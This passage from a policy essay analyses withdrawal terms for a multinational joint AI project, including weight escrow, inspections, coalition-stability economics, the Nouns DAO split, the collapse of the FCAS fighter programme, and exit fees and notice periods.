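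With hosted access, the operator keeps the weights, watches for misuse and installs fixes. If A is the operator, B depends on A again. A neutral state could run the model for B instead, but its data centre would be another target for thieves.

The members could also combine hosted access with a later copy of the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened wider access over the internet, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A joint project could give B hosted access from the day it left and release the weights from escrow once B's data centre had passed a security inspection. B would want an independent inspector and a firm deadline, because A could otherwise keep finding faults until open models had caught up.

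### Duties that outlast membership

If B receives a copy, the treaty could require B to guard it, admit inspectors and give it to nobody else. The treaty would have to state that these duties continue after B withdraws, since they would otherwise lapse.

Inspectors could check the locks, staff vetting and access records at B's declared site. To discourage secret transfers, A could put a slightly different pattern in each member's copy of the weights, so that a leaked model could be traced to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such methods but notes that making them resistant to later changes in the model is an unsolved problem.

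People may be a better source of information about hidden copies, since somebody has to make and store them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and offer them asylum. Returning engineers could also be a risk if another government offered them jobs. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for using incentives as well as penalties. It was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

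It is less clear who would enforce these duties. The Security Council could impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and A, B or a close ally might be one of the five. Scher and colleagues' draft would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but only after the treaty's Executive Council voted unanimously. A could cut off B's chip supplies on its own, but if it needed no one else's approval, it might invent a violation to weaken a rival. An independent tribunal would be fairer, but it could not recover a file that B had already passed on.

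A financial penalty might work better if B was leaving with money as well as weights. Suppose A owed B a refund of $10 billion. A could deposit the money in a neutral country, and an independent panel could release it in twelve monthly instalments as long as B kept its promises. Halfway through the year, B would still have $5 billion to lose. This would discourage a quick sale of the weights, unless a buyer offered more than the remaining instalments. It would do less to prevent theft, because B can't promise that its defences will hold, but the panel could withhold money if B failed an inspection.

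The duties could end sooner than nuclear ones, because plutonium remains usable in a bomb for thousands of years, while open models might overtake B's copy within a year. B may be more willing to accept inspections if it knows when they will end. For abilities that open developers had decided never to release, such as help with biological weapons, the duties would need to continue until a panel judged that B's copy no longer added to the risk.

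A should accept similar duties. If someone stole the weights from A's data centre, B's citizens would be in danger too, and after leaving the project B would have no vote on how A protected the weights.

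## Does a right to leave make the project more likely to break up?

The other main objection to generous exit terms is that one departure may lead to others. If B can leave with something valuable, it may go at the first serious quarrel. The project is then smaller and worth less to the remaining members, so another may leave too. The result could be a run, in which each departure gives those who remain more reason to leave.

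### What keeps a member in

Economists worked out the basic condition while studying environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties, so each state must find it worthwhile to stay. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, write this as

Q(s − i) < P(s)

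Here P(s) is what country i gets as a member of coalition s, and Q(s − i) is what it gets after leaving while the others stay. A member stays as long as membership is worth more than leaving. The coalition is stable only if no outsider wants to join either.

Environmental treaties often fail this test. In an example from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten identical countries can each pay to cut a shared pollutant. With no treaty, each gets 3,800. If all ten cooperate, each gets 20,000, but a country that leaves while the other nine keep cooperating gets 32,600. Countries keep leaving until only three remain. Each of the three gets 4,600, and a fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out.

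Environmental treaties are hard to hold together because countries outside them get cleaner air without helping to reduce pollution. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking such treaties to benefits that can be limited to members, for instance by tying a climate agreement to a research partnership that only signatories can use. A joint AI project can limit its models and chips to members, so a state that leaves with nothing loses most of the benefit. Letting a departing state take its share weakens this incentive to stay, because the state keeps some of what only members used to have.

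Some benefits of an AI project would reach outsiders too. If the members agree to test their models more slowly and carefully than they would alone, everyone is safer, including a state that has left to go faster. A project whose main purpose is caution is therefore closer to the pollution example than one meant mainly to give its members a good model.

### A run among four members

Suppose four states share a project. Each gets 30 with all four in it, 22 if three are left and 14 if two are left. The amount falls because the remaining members have to cover the same fixed costs with less money and fewer researchers. The table compares two exit payoffs, each assumed to be the same for every member, regardless of who has already left.

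| Members remaining | Value of staying | Exit payoff of 20 | Exit payoff of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 30 | Everyone stays | Everyone stays |
| Three | 22 | Everyone stays | Members leave |
| Two | 14 | Members leave | Members leave |

With a payoff of 20, the project survives one departure but not two. With a payoff of 24, it is just as stable while all four are in it, but one departure is enough to break it up. A government could see that nobody wants to leave the full project and still miss how fragile it is.

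Something still has to cause the first departure. One member might elect a government that dislikes the project, or its own exit might become worth 35. In the second case, the others could pay it to stay. The four members get 120 between them, so if the other three gave up 5 in total, they would still have more than 28 each, which is above 24. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro, 1993) finds that payments among countries can enlarge a coalition, but only with some form of commitment. If a member took the 5 and asked for another 5 the next year, the others would soon lose patience.

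If the exit payoff is 24, payments among the remaining members can't keep the project together after the first departure. The three of them get 66 in total, and they would need 72, or 24 each, for all three to want to stay.

Carraro and Siniscalco also point out that much depends on what a leaver expects the others to do. Their own condition assumes that the others stay. Some economists assume that the whole coalition collapses when one member leaves, while others assume that a member considers every later departure before deciding whether to leave. These differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether large coalitions can last, a dispute that Tulkens (1997) sets out in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*.

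How much these expectations matter to B depends on what it takes when it leaves. If B keeps a share of the profits, a collapse would hurt it, so it has a reason not to start one. If B leaves with a copy of the weights and its own chips, it can be fairly indifferent to what happens to the project afterwards.

The condition also covers only one departure at a time. Two members who each get 30 by staying would not leave separately for 20 each, but they might leave together if pooling their copies, chips and staff gave them 32 each. In one of the models that Carraro and Siniscalco review, fifteen identical countries form two separate agreements, one with nine members and the other with six. The founders of an AI project should therefore check which groups of members could leave together.

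### Who pays, and who goes first

A bank run is worse than the run in the table because a bank has too little cash for everyone and pays whoever arrives first. Depositors who think the bank is sound may still rush to withdraw because they expect others to. If every member of the AI project is sure of getting 24 whenever it leaves, it has no need to rush. It can stay and collect 30, and still leave with 24 if another member goes.

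If the project has set aside only enough money for two payouts, a nervous member has a good reason to leave before the others. Members have the same reason to leave early if the treaty pays early leavers more than late ones, or if payouts are made in chips and the first to leave can choose the newest ones.

The risk of a breakup also depends on where the payout comes from. Suppose that 9 of a leaver's 20 is cash from the three who remain, so each owes 3. Staying is then worth 19 to each of them instead of 22. If a second member could leave with 20 and escape its debt to the first, it would go. If it still owed the 3 after leaving, it would get only 17, so it would stay. The treaty should therefore make every member pay its share of earlier payouts even if it leaves later. Giving a leaver a copy of the weights doesn't create this problem, because the others keep their own copies.

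### When members would want to go

The most obvious danger is a breakthrough. Members cooperate because none of them could build a frontier model alone. If the project produced a model that could do most of the work of its own research staff, each member would need its partners less. A copy worth 20 to each of the four members the week before might now be worth 35. They would then get 140 in total by splitting up, compared with 120 by staying together, so no payments among them could make staying worthwhile for all four.

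The breakthrough would also make membership more valuable if the members needed their pooled chips to use the new model or to build the next one. A model that ran well on a few thousand chips would therefore be more likely to split the project than one that needed the whole cluster.

A shift in power is slower but can have a similar effect. If one member's economy or chip industry grows quickly, it may want a larger share of the benefits, and eventually more than its partners can give up and still gain from staying. In the example, the other three can each get 24 by leaving, so they can give the rising member at most 48.

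A member that expects to lose bargaining power might leave even earlier. Suppose the figures are yearly, and B expects to get 30 in each of the next two years but only 15 in each of the two after that, because A will by then be strong enough to dictate terms. B gets 90 in total if it stays throughout, and 96 if it leaves now and gets 24 a year. If it stays for two years and then leaves on the same terms, it gets 108. B will therefore stay for at least two more years if it trusts A to honour the exit right later, and leave now if it doesn't. An exit right can thus delay a breakup if members trust it, but may hasten one if they don't.

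### An AI that comes to favour some members

Members might also want to leave because the shared AI has started to favour others. This could happen without anyone cheating, according to a result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017).

Critch considers two parties with different goals and different beliefs about the world who build a machine to act for both of them. The machine's policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proves that giving each party's wishes a fixed weight, such as half each, is generally inefficient when their beliefs differ. Under an efficient policy, the weights must shift over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed.

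In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half of the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 90% of 30, or 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

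Governments disagree about more important questions. Suppose government A thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will automate most office work within two years, government B puts the chance at 20%, and the joint AI starts by weighing their interests equally. If the automation happens, the AI gives 80% of the weight to A's interests and 20% to B's. If A is right about a second question by the same margin, its share rises to about 94%. B agreed to these terms at the start because it expected its own share to grow.

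B now has a strong reason to leave. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the theorem to treaties and joint ventures, and notes that such contracts could help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. An exit right makes that harder. If Bob can see that the cake is red and then leave with half of it, he will, and Alice will do the same if it is green. Each can then expect only 20, which is 7 less than without the exit right.

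The members could avoid this by suspending the right to leave before the outcome is known and restoring it later, though B would be unwise to accept that for anything it couldn't do without. They could also make smaller bets, so that the loser still gets more by staying than by leaving. Critch acknowledges that his theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without an agreement, so some efficient policies would be worse for one party than no deal.

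The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped trying to change each other's minds. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where the parties keep some control over the system after creating it, as members of a joint project would through their votes. We know of no project that plans to train an AI this way, but ordinary politics could produce a milder version. If A's forecasts keep proving right, the other members may start giving A's engineers more chips and A's ministers more influence, and B may feel that the project no longer serves its interests.

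### Would they join without a way out?

In the case so far, the four states are already members. A government deciding whether to join has to consider that the project might turn out badly. Suppose it sees a 70% chance of gaining 30 and a 30% chance of losing 20, perhaps because the project becomes unsafe or A takes control of it. Staying out is worth 17. If it could never leave, joining would be worth 15 on average, so it would stay out. If it could leave with nothing as soon as things went wrong, joining would be worth 21, so it would join. A payout of 10 on leaving would raise the value of joining to 24.

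In this example, most of the benefit comes from the right to stop, and the payout adds less. That matters because the payout drives a run. But the right alone might not be enough for a state that would have to close its own programme, as B did, because leaving with nothing could be nearly as bad for it as staying.

Finke refers readers to Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) for a full discussion of withdrawal terms as an incentive to join a treaty. States that want such terms also tend to slow each other's exit. Roughly seven in ten of the agreements Koremenos and Nau analysed require at least four months' notice.

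States rarely leave international organisations. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, Goodbye*, counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, or about three a year in total. They found that withdrawals were more closely linked to international politics, such as a state's preferences drifting away from those of the other members, than to rising nationalism. They also found evidence that one departure made others more likely, which gives some support to the worry about runs.

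The consequences of a right to leave vary among the treaties that Finke surveys. The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice, and no other state has left it. No state has ever used the withdrawal clause of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two sides, so it ended when the United States left in June 2002. The next day Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear missiles. This resembled a run of exits, although it spread from one treaty to another.

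None of these agreements offered a departing member anything as valuable as a frontier model, so their good record is only weak evidence about a project that did. The Paris Agreement's record is also weak evidence because a state can ignore most of the agreement's demands and remain a member. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted the emission plans due that February.

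States that find leaving awkward can stop cooperating in other ways. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty instead of withdrawing, even though the treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. A joint AI project with no right to leave could formally keep all its members while several had stopped sending money or their best people.

Martijn Huysmans and Christophe Crombez (2020) studied exit from political unions in *Making Exit Costly but Efficient*. As the title suggests, they think leaving should cost something, but not so much that it prevents a separation that makes sense overall. For the AI project, this favours a payment to the remaining members over an obstacle that benefits no member. Paying A 5 on leaving would discourage B as much as spending 5 on three years of litigation, but the money would go to A instead of to lawyers.

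### What company law did about withdrawals

Businesses faced a similar choice in the nineteenth century. A partner in an ordinary partnership could usually end it at any time and demand a share of its assets, and a dead partner's heirs could do the same. Merchants could tolerate this because they could sell their stock and divide the cash, but it was much more dangerous for a firm that had put its money into factories and specialised machines, which might fetch very little in a hurried sale.

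In *Locking In Capital* (2003), the legal scholar Margaret Blair argues that the corporation became popular partly because it solved this problem. Shareholders gave up the right to take their money out and a board controlled the assets, so managers could make investments that would take many years to pay off. One of her examples is the Singer sewing machine business, which began as a partnership and became a corporation in 1863. When Isaac Singer died in 1875, he left a fortune to some twenty children by several women. The heirs quarreled over his will, but they couldn't force the company to sell its factories.

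A data centre full of AI chips is more like Singer's factories than a merchant's stock, so the argument for locking in members' capital seems strong. But even when capital is locked in, shareholders can leave by selling their shares. B would find it much harder to sell its place, because the buyer would also get access to the models, and the other members would want a veto over the choice of buyer.

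Locked-in shareholders can also be exploited. In a small company whose shares nobody wants to buy, the majority can stop paying dividends and give itself well-paid jobs. The minority can't withdraw its money and may have to ask a court for help. B would be in the same position in a project controlled by A, except that no court could reliably make A pay. If the project locks in B's capital to protect itself, B therefore needs some other protection against being exploited.

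### The Nouns split of 2023

By contrast, a recent online experiment called Nouns gave members an easy exit with a full share of the assets. Nouns was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote using digital tokens and whose main rules run automatically as computer code. It auctioned one token a day and put the proceeds into a common treasury, which members spent on projects they voted for.

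Some members of Nouns thought the group was wasting money. In 2023, it adopted a rule to protect dissenting minorities. If the holders of 20% of the tokens asked to leave, they could set up a new organisation and take their proportional share of the treasury. Everyone else then had seven days to decide whether to join them.

When members first used the rule that September, holders of more than half the tokens left, taking about $27 million of the roughly $50 million treasury. Many of them were seeking a profit rather than dissenting in the usual sense. Tokens had been selling for less than their share of the treasury, so traders could buy them, leave with the others and keep the difference.

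The stability condition predicts this outcome, because the exit payoff was higher than the market price, which was a fair measure of what membership was worth. The original Nouns carried on with its remaining members and money, so even a very generous exit right didn't destroy it. Losing half its resources would hurt an AI project more, because half a treasury can still fund half as many projects, while half a cluster may be unable to train a competitive model in time.

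States can't join a treaty as quickly as traders can buy tokens, but a state could still join a few months before the project finished a new model, contribute very little, and leave with a copy. The members could prevent this by making the payout grow with length of membership. If a state earned a quarter of its full payout each year, one that left after six months would get an eighth. A state either has the weights or doesn't, so for weights the treaty could require a minimum period of membership before a state could leave with a copy.

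### The fighter that France and Germany abandoned

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) shows how a large project between states can break up. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined later. They planned a new fighter jet that would fly with drones, linked by a secure network called the combat cloud. The jet would replace France's Rafales and the Eurofighters of Germany and Spain from about 2040.

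On 8 June 2026 France and Germany gave up on their joint fighter jet. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, put the project's cost at €100 billion and reported that Chancellor Merz and President Macron saw no prospect of ending months of deadlock. According to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), a German official blamed the companies involved, Dassault for France and Airbus for Germany and Spain. It is less clear which country left. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Germany had told France it wanted to withdraw.

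Both companies had good outside options. Dassault builds the Rafale, and Airbus is one of the builders of the Eurofighter. Neither had closed its own operations as B did, and RUSI's *FCAS* notes that both were openly discussing other fighters before the project ended. Having these options probably made each less willing to give way over who would lead and who would do which work.

But the partners also wanted different aircraft. Rinke reports that Merz said Germany didn't need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and that he had questioned whether it needed a new crewed fighter at all. If joint development makes every partner pay for features only one needs, the project may be worth less than two separate ones. In that case, breaking up could be the right decision, and harsher exit terms would only have delayed it.

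Within two days of the break, Airbus and seven other companies announced a consortium to build a new fighter, as Space War reported in *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Spanish companies then formed their own group to press their government for a plan, according to Aviation Week's *Spanish Industry Follows Germans In Post-FCAS Teaming*. Spain had lost the joint jet because its two larger partners couldn't agree. A small member of an AI project could likewise lose everything in a quarrel between two others, so it needs a payout if the project ends as well as if it chooses to leave.

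The timing may have mattered too. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, reported that the existing contracts were due to end in 2026. When a contract expires, an unhappy partner can leave without breaking a promise by declining to sign the next one.

Germany still had no replacement in the autumn. An internal defence ministry paper reportedly favoured building a fighter with Sweden and Spain over joining a programme run by Britain, Italy and Japan, but the government had not decided (Linnemann, 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*). Linnemann thinks the Swedish option would require Germany to rebuild its government structures, industrial partnerships and development work. Sweden is also at an earlier stage of planning than Germany had reached in FCAS, and there is no guarantee that Airbus would work better with Sweden's Saab than it had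 with Dassault. By mid-November Germany had still not chosen a partner, and there was criticism from Italy (Linnemann, 2026, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*).

So Germany left with skilled companies and nine years of experience, but no programme that uses them. It can perhaps take a few months to decide what to do about an aircraft due in 2040. A state that leaves an AI project has to decide faster, because its copy of the weights may lose its lead over open models in about seven months.

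The partners did save part of the project, the combat cloud, which the German official told AFP would continue as a European system. An AI treaty could allow for a partial split like this by separating its parts, so that members who disagreed about training the next model could still share safety tests or a data centre. Without that separation, a state that wanted to leave one part would have to leave the whole treaty.

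### Fees, lock-ins and staged payouts

Members can slow a run of departures in several ways, each with a drawback. One is an exit fee, which reduces what a leaver gets. In the four-member example, a fee of 3 cuts the exit payoff from 24 to 21, so the project survives one departure. A fee of 11 cuts it to 13, so the project survives two. If the fee goes to the remaining members, it also makes staying more attractive.

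But a fee of 11 would remove almost half of B's outside option, and A could then pressure B as if the exit right hardly existed. A better rule might be to charge the fee when B leaves for its own reasons and waive it when A has broken the treaty or changed the alignment target over B's objection. A and B would argue about who was at fault for the departure, so an independent tribunal would have to decide quickly.

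A lock-in period forbids departures for a time. The ITER fusion project allowed no departures for ten years, and the Paris Agreement allowed no notice of withdrawal for three. Finke describes how the United States used the Paris withdrawal clause soon after the agreement took effect and left once the waiting time was over. The lock-in delayed the departure but did not change the government's decision, although a delay can be useful if an election falls within it.

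An AI project's lock-in could last until a new data centre is running, so that nobody withdraws money halfway through construction. It shouldn't end for everyone on the same day, because members who had been waiting to leave could then all go at once, and those who had been content might follow. If each member's right to leave began in a different month, the others would have time to adjust after each departure.

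Staged payouts help when a leaver is compensated in money. If the project owed a leaver $50 billion at once, it might have to sell chips, which would weaken it and encourage others to leave. It could more easily pay $10 billion a year for five years. The leaver would bear more risk, because the project could stop paying after the first year, so some of the money should be held in a neutral country from the start.

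Staging works badly for weights and chips because both quickly lose value relative to newer ones. If B received its copy of the weights a year after leaving, it could probably download a better model by then. A treaty could therefore require prompt delivery of the weights, spread out the payments, and rely on the fee to discourage a rush to leave.

### When notice starts a race

A notice period gives the other members time to adjust, but they also learn that B will soon be a competitor, and they may act on that at once. A might move B's engineers off sensitive projects, while B might copy whatever it can still access and start hiring. Other members might give notice as a precaution, particularly if they can revoke it without penalty. The project could then appear to be collapsing even though only one member intended to leave.

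The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice to leave, and one member's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the navies spent the next two years designing the ships they would soon be free to build. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, and Japan began the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, that November. The notice period gave every navy a date to start building, though it didn't cause the rivalry. It also kept Britain from being taken by surprise.

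Racing would be more dangerous in AI because the competitors might cut back on safety. Critch and Russell warn that if two nations can't agree on what a shared AI should do, they may rush to build separate systems, with less time to make either safe. AI would also advance much more during a long notice period than battleships did. At the pace METR measured, frontier models would handle tasks about ten times as long at the end of a twelve-month notice period as at the start.

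The members could agree to a standstill, under which neither side starts a larger training run until the notice period ends. If outside rivals were close behind, the project would lose much of its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a four-month standstill in an American-led project would use up two-thirds of the lead, and a twelve-month one all of it.

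A less disruptive rule would let both sides keep training, but until B has left, each would have to meet the project's safety tests and host the other side's inspectors at its sites. The treaty could also charge a fee to any member that gives notice and then revokes it, to discourage members from giving notice as a precaution. The fee would have to be small, because the project usually gains when a member decides to stay.
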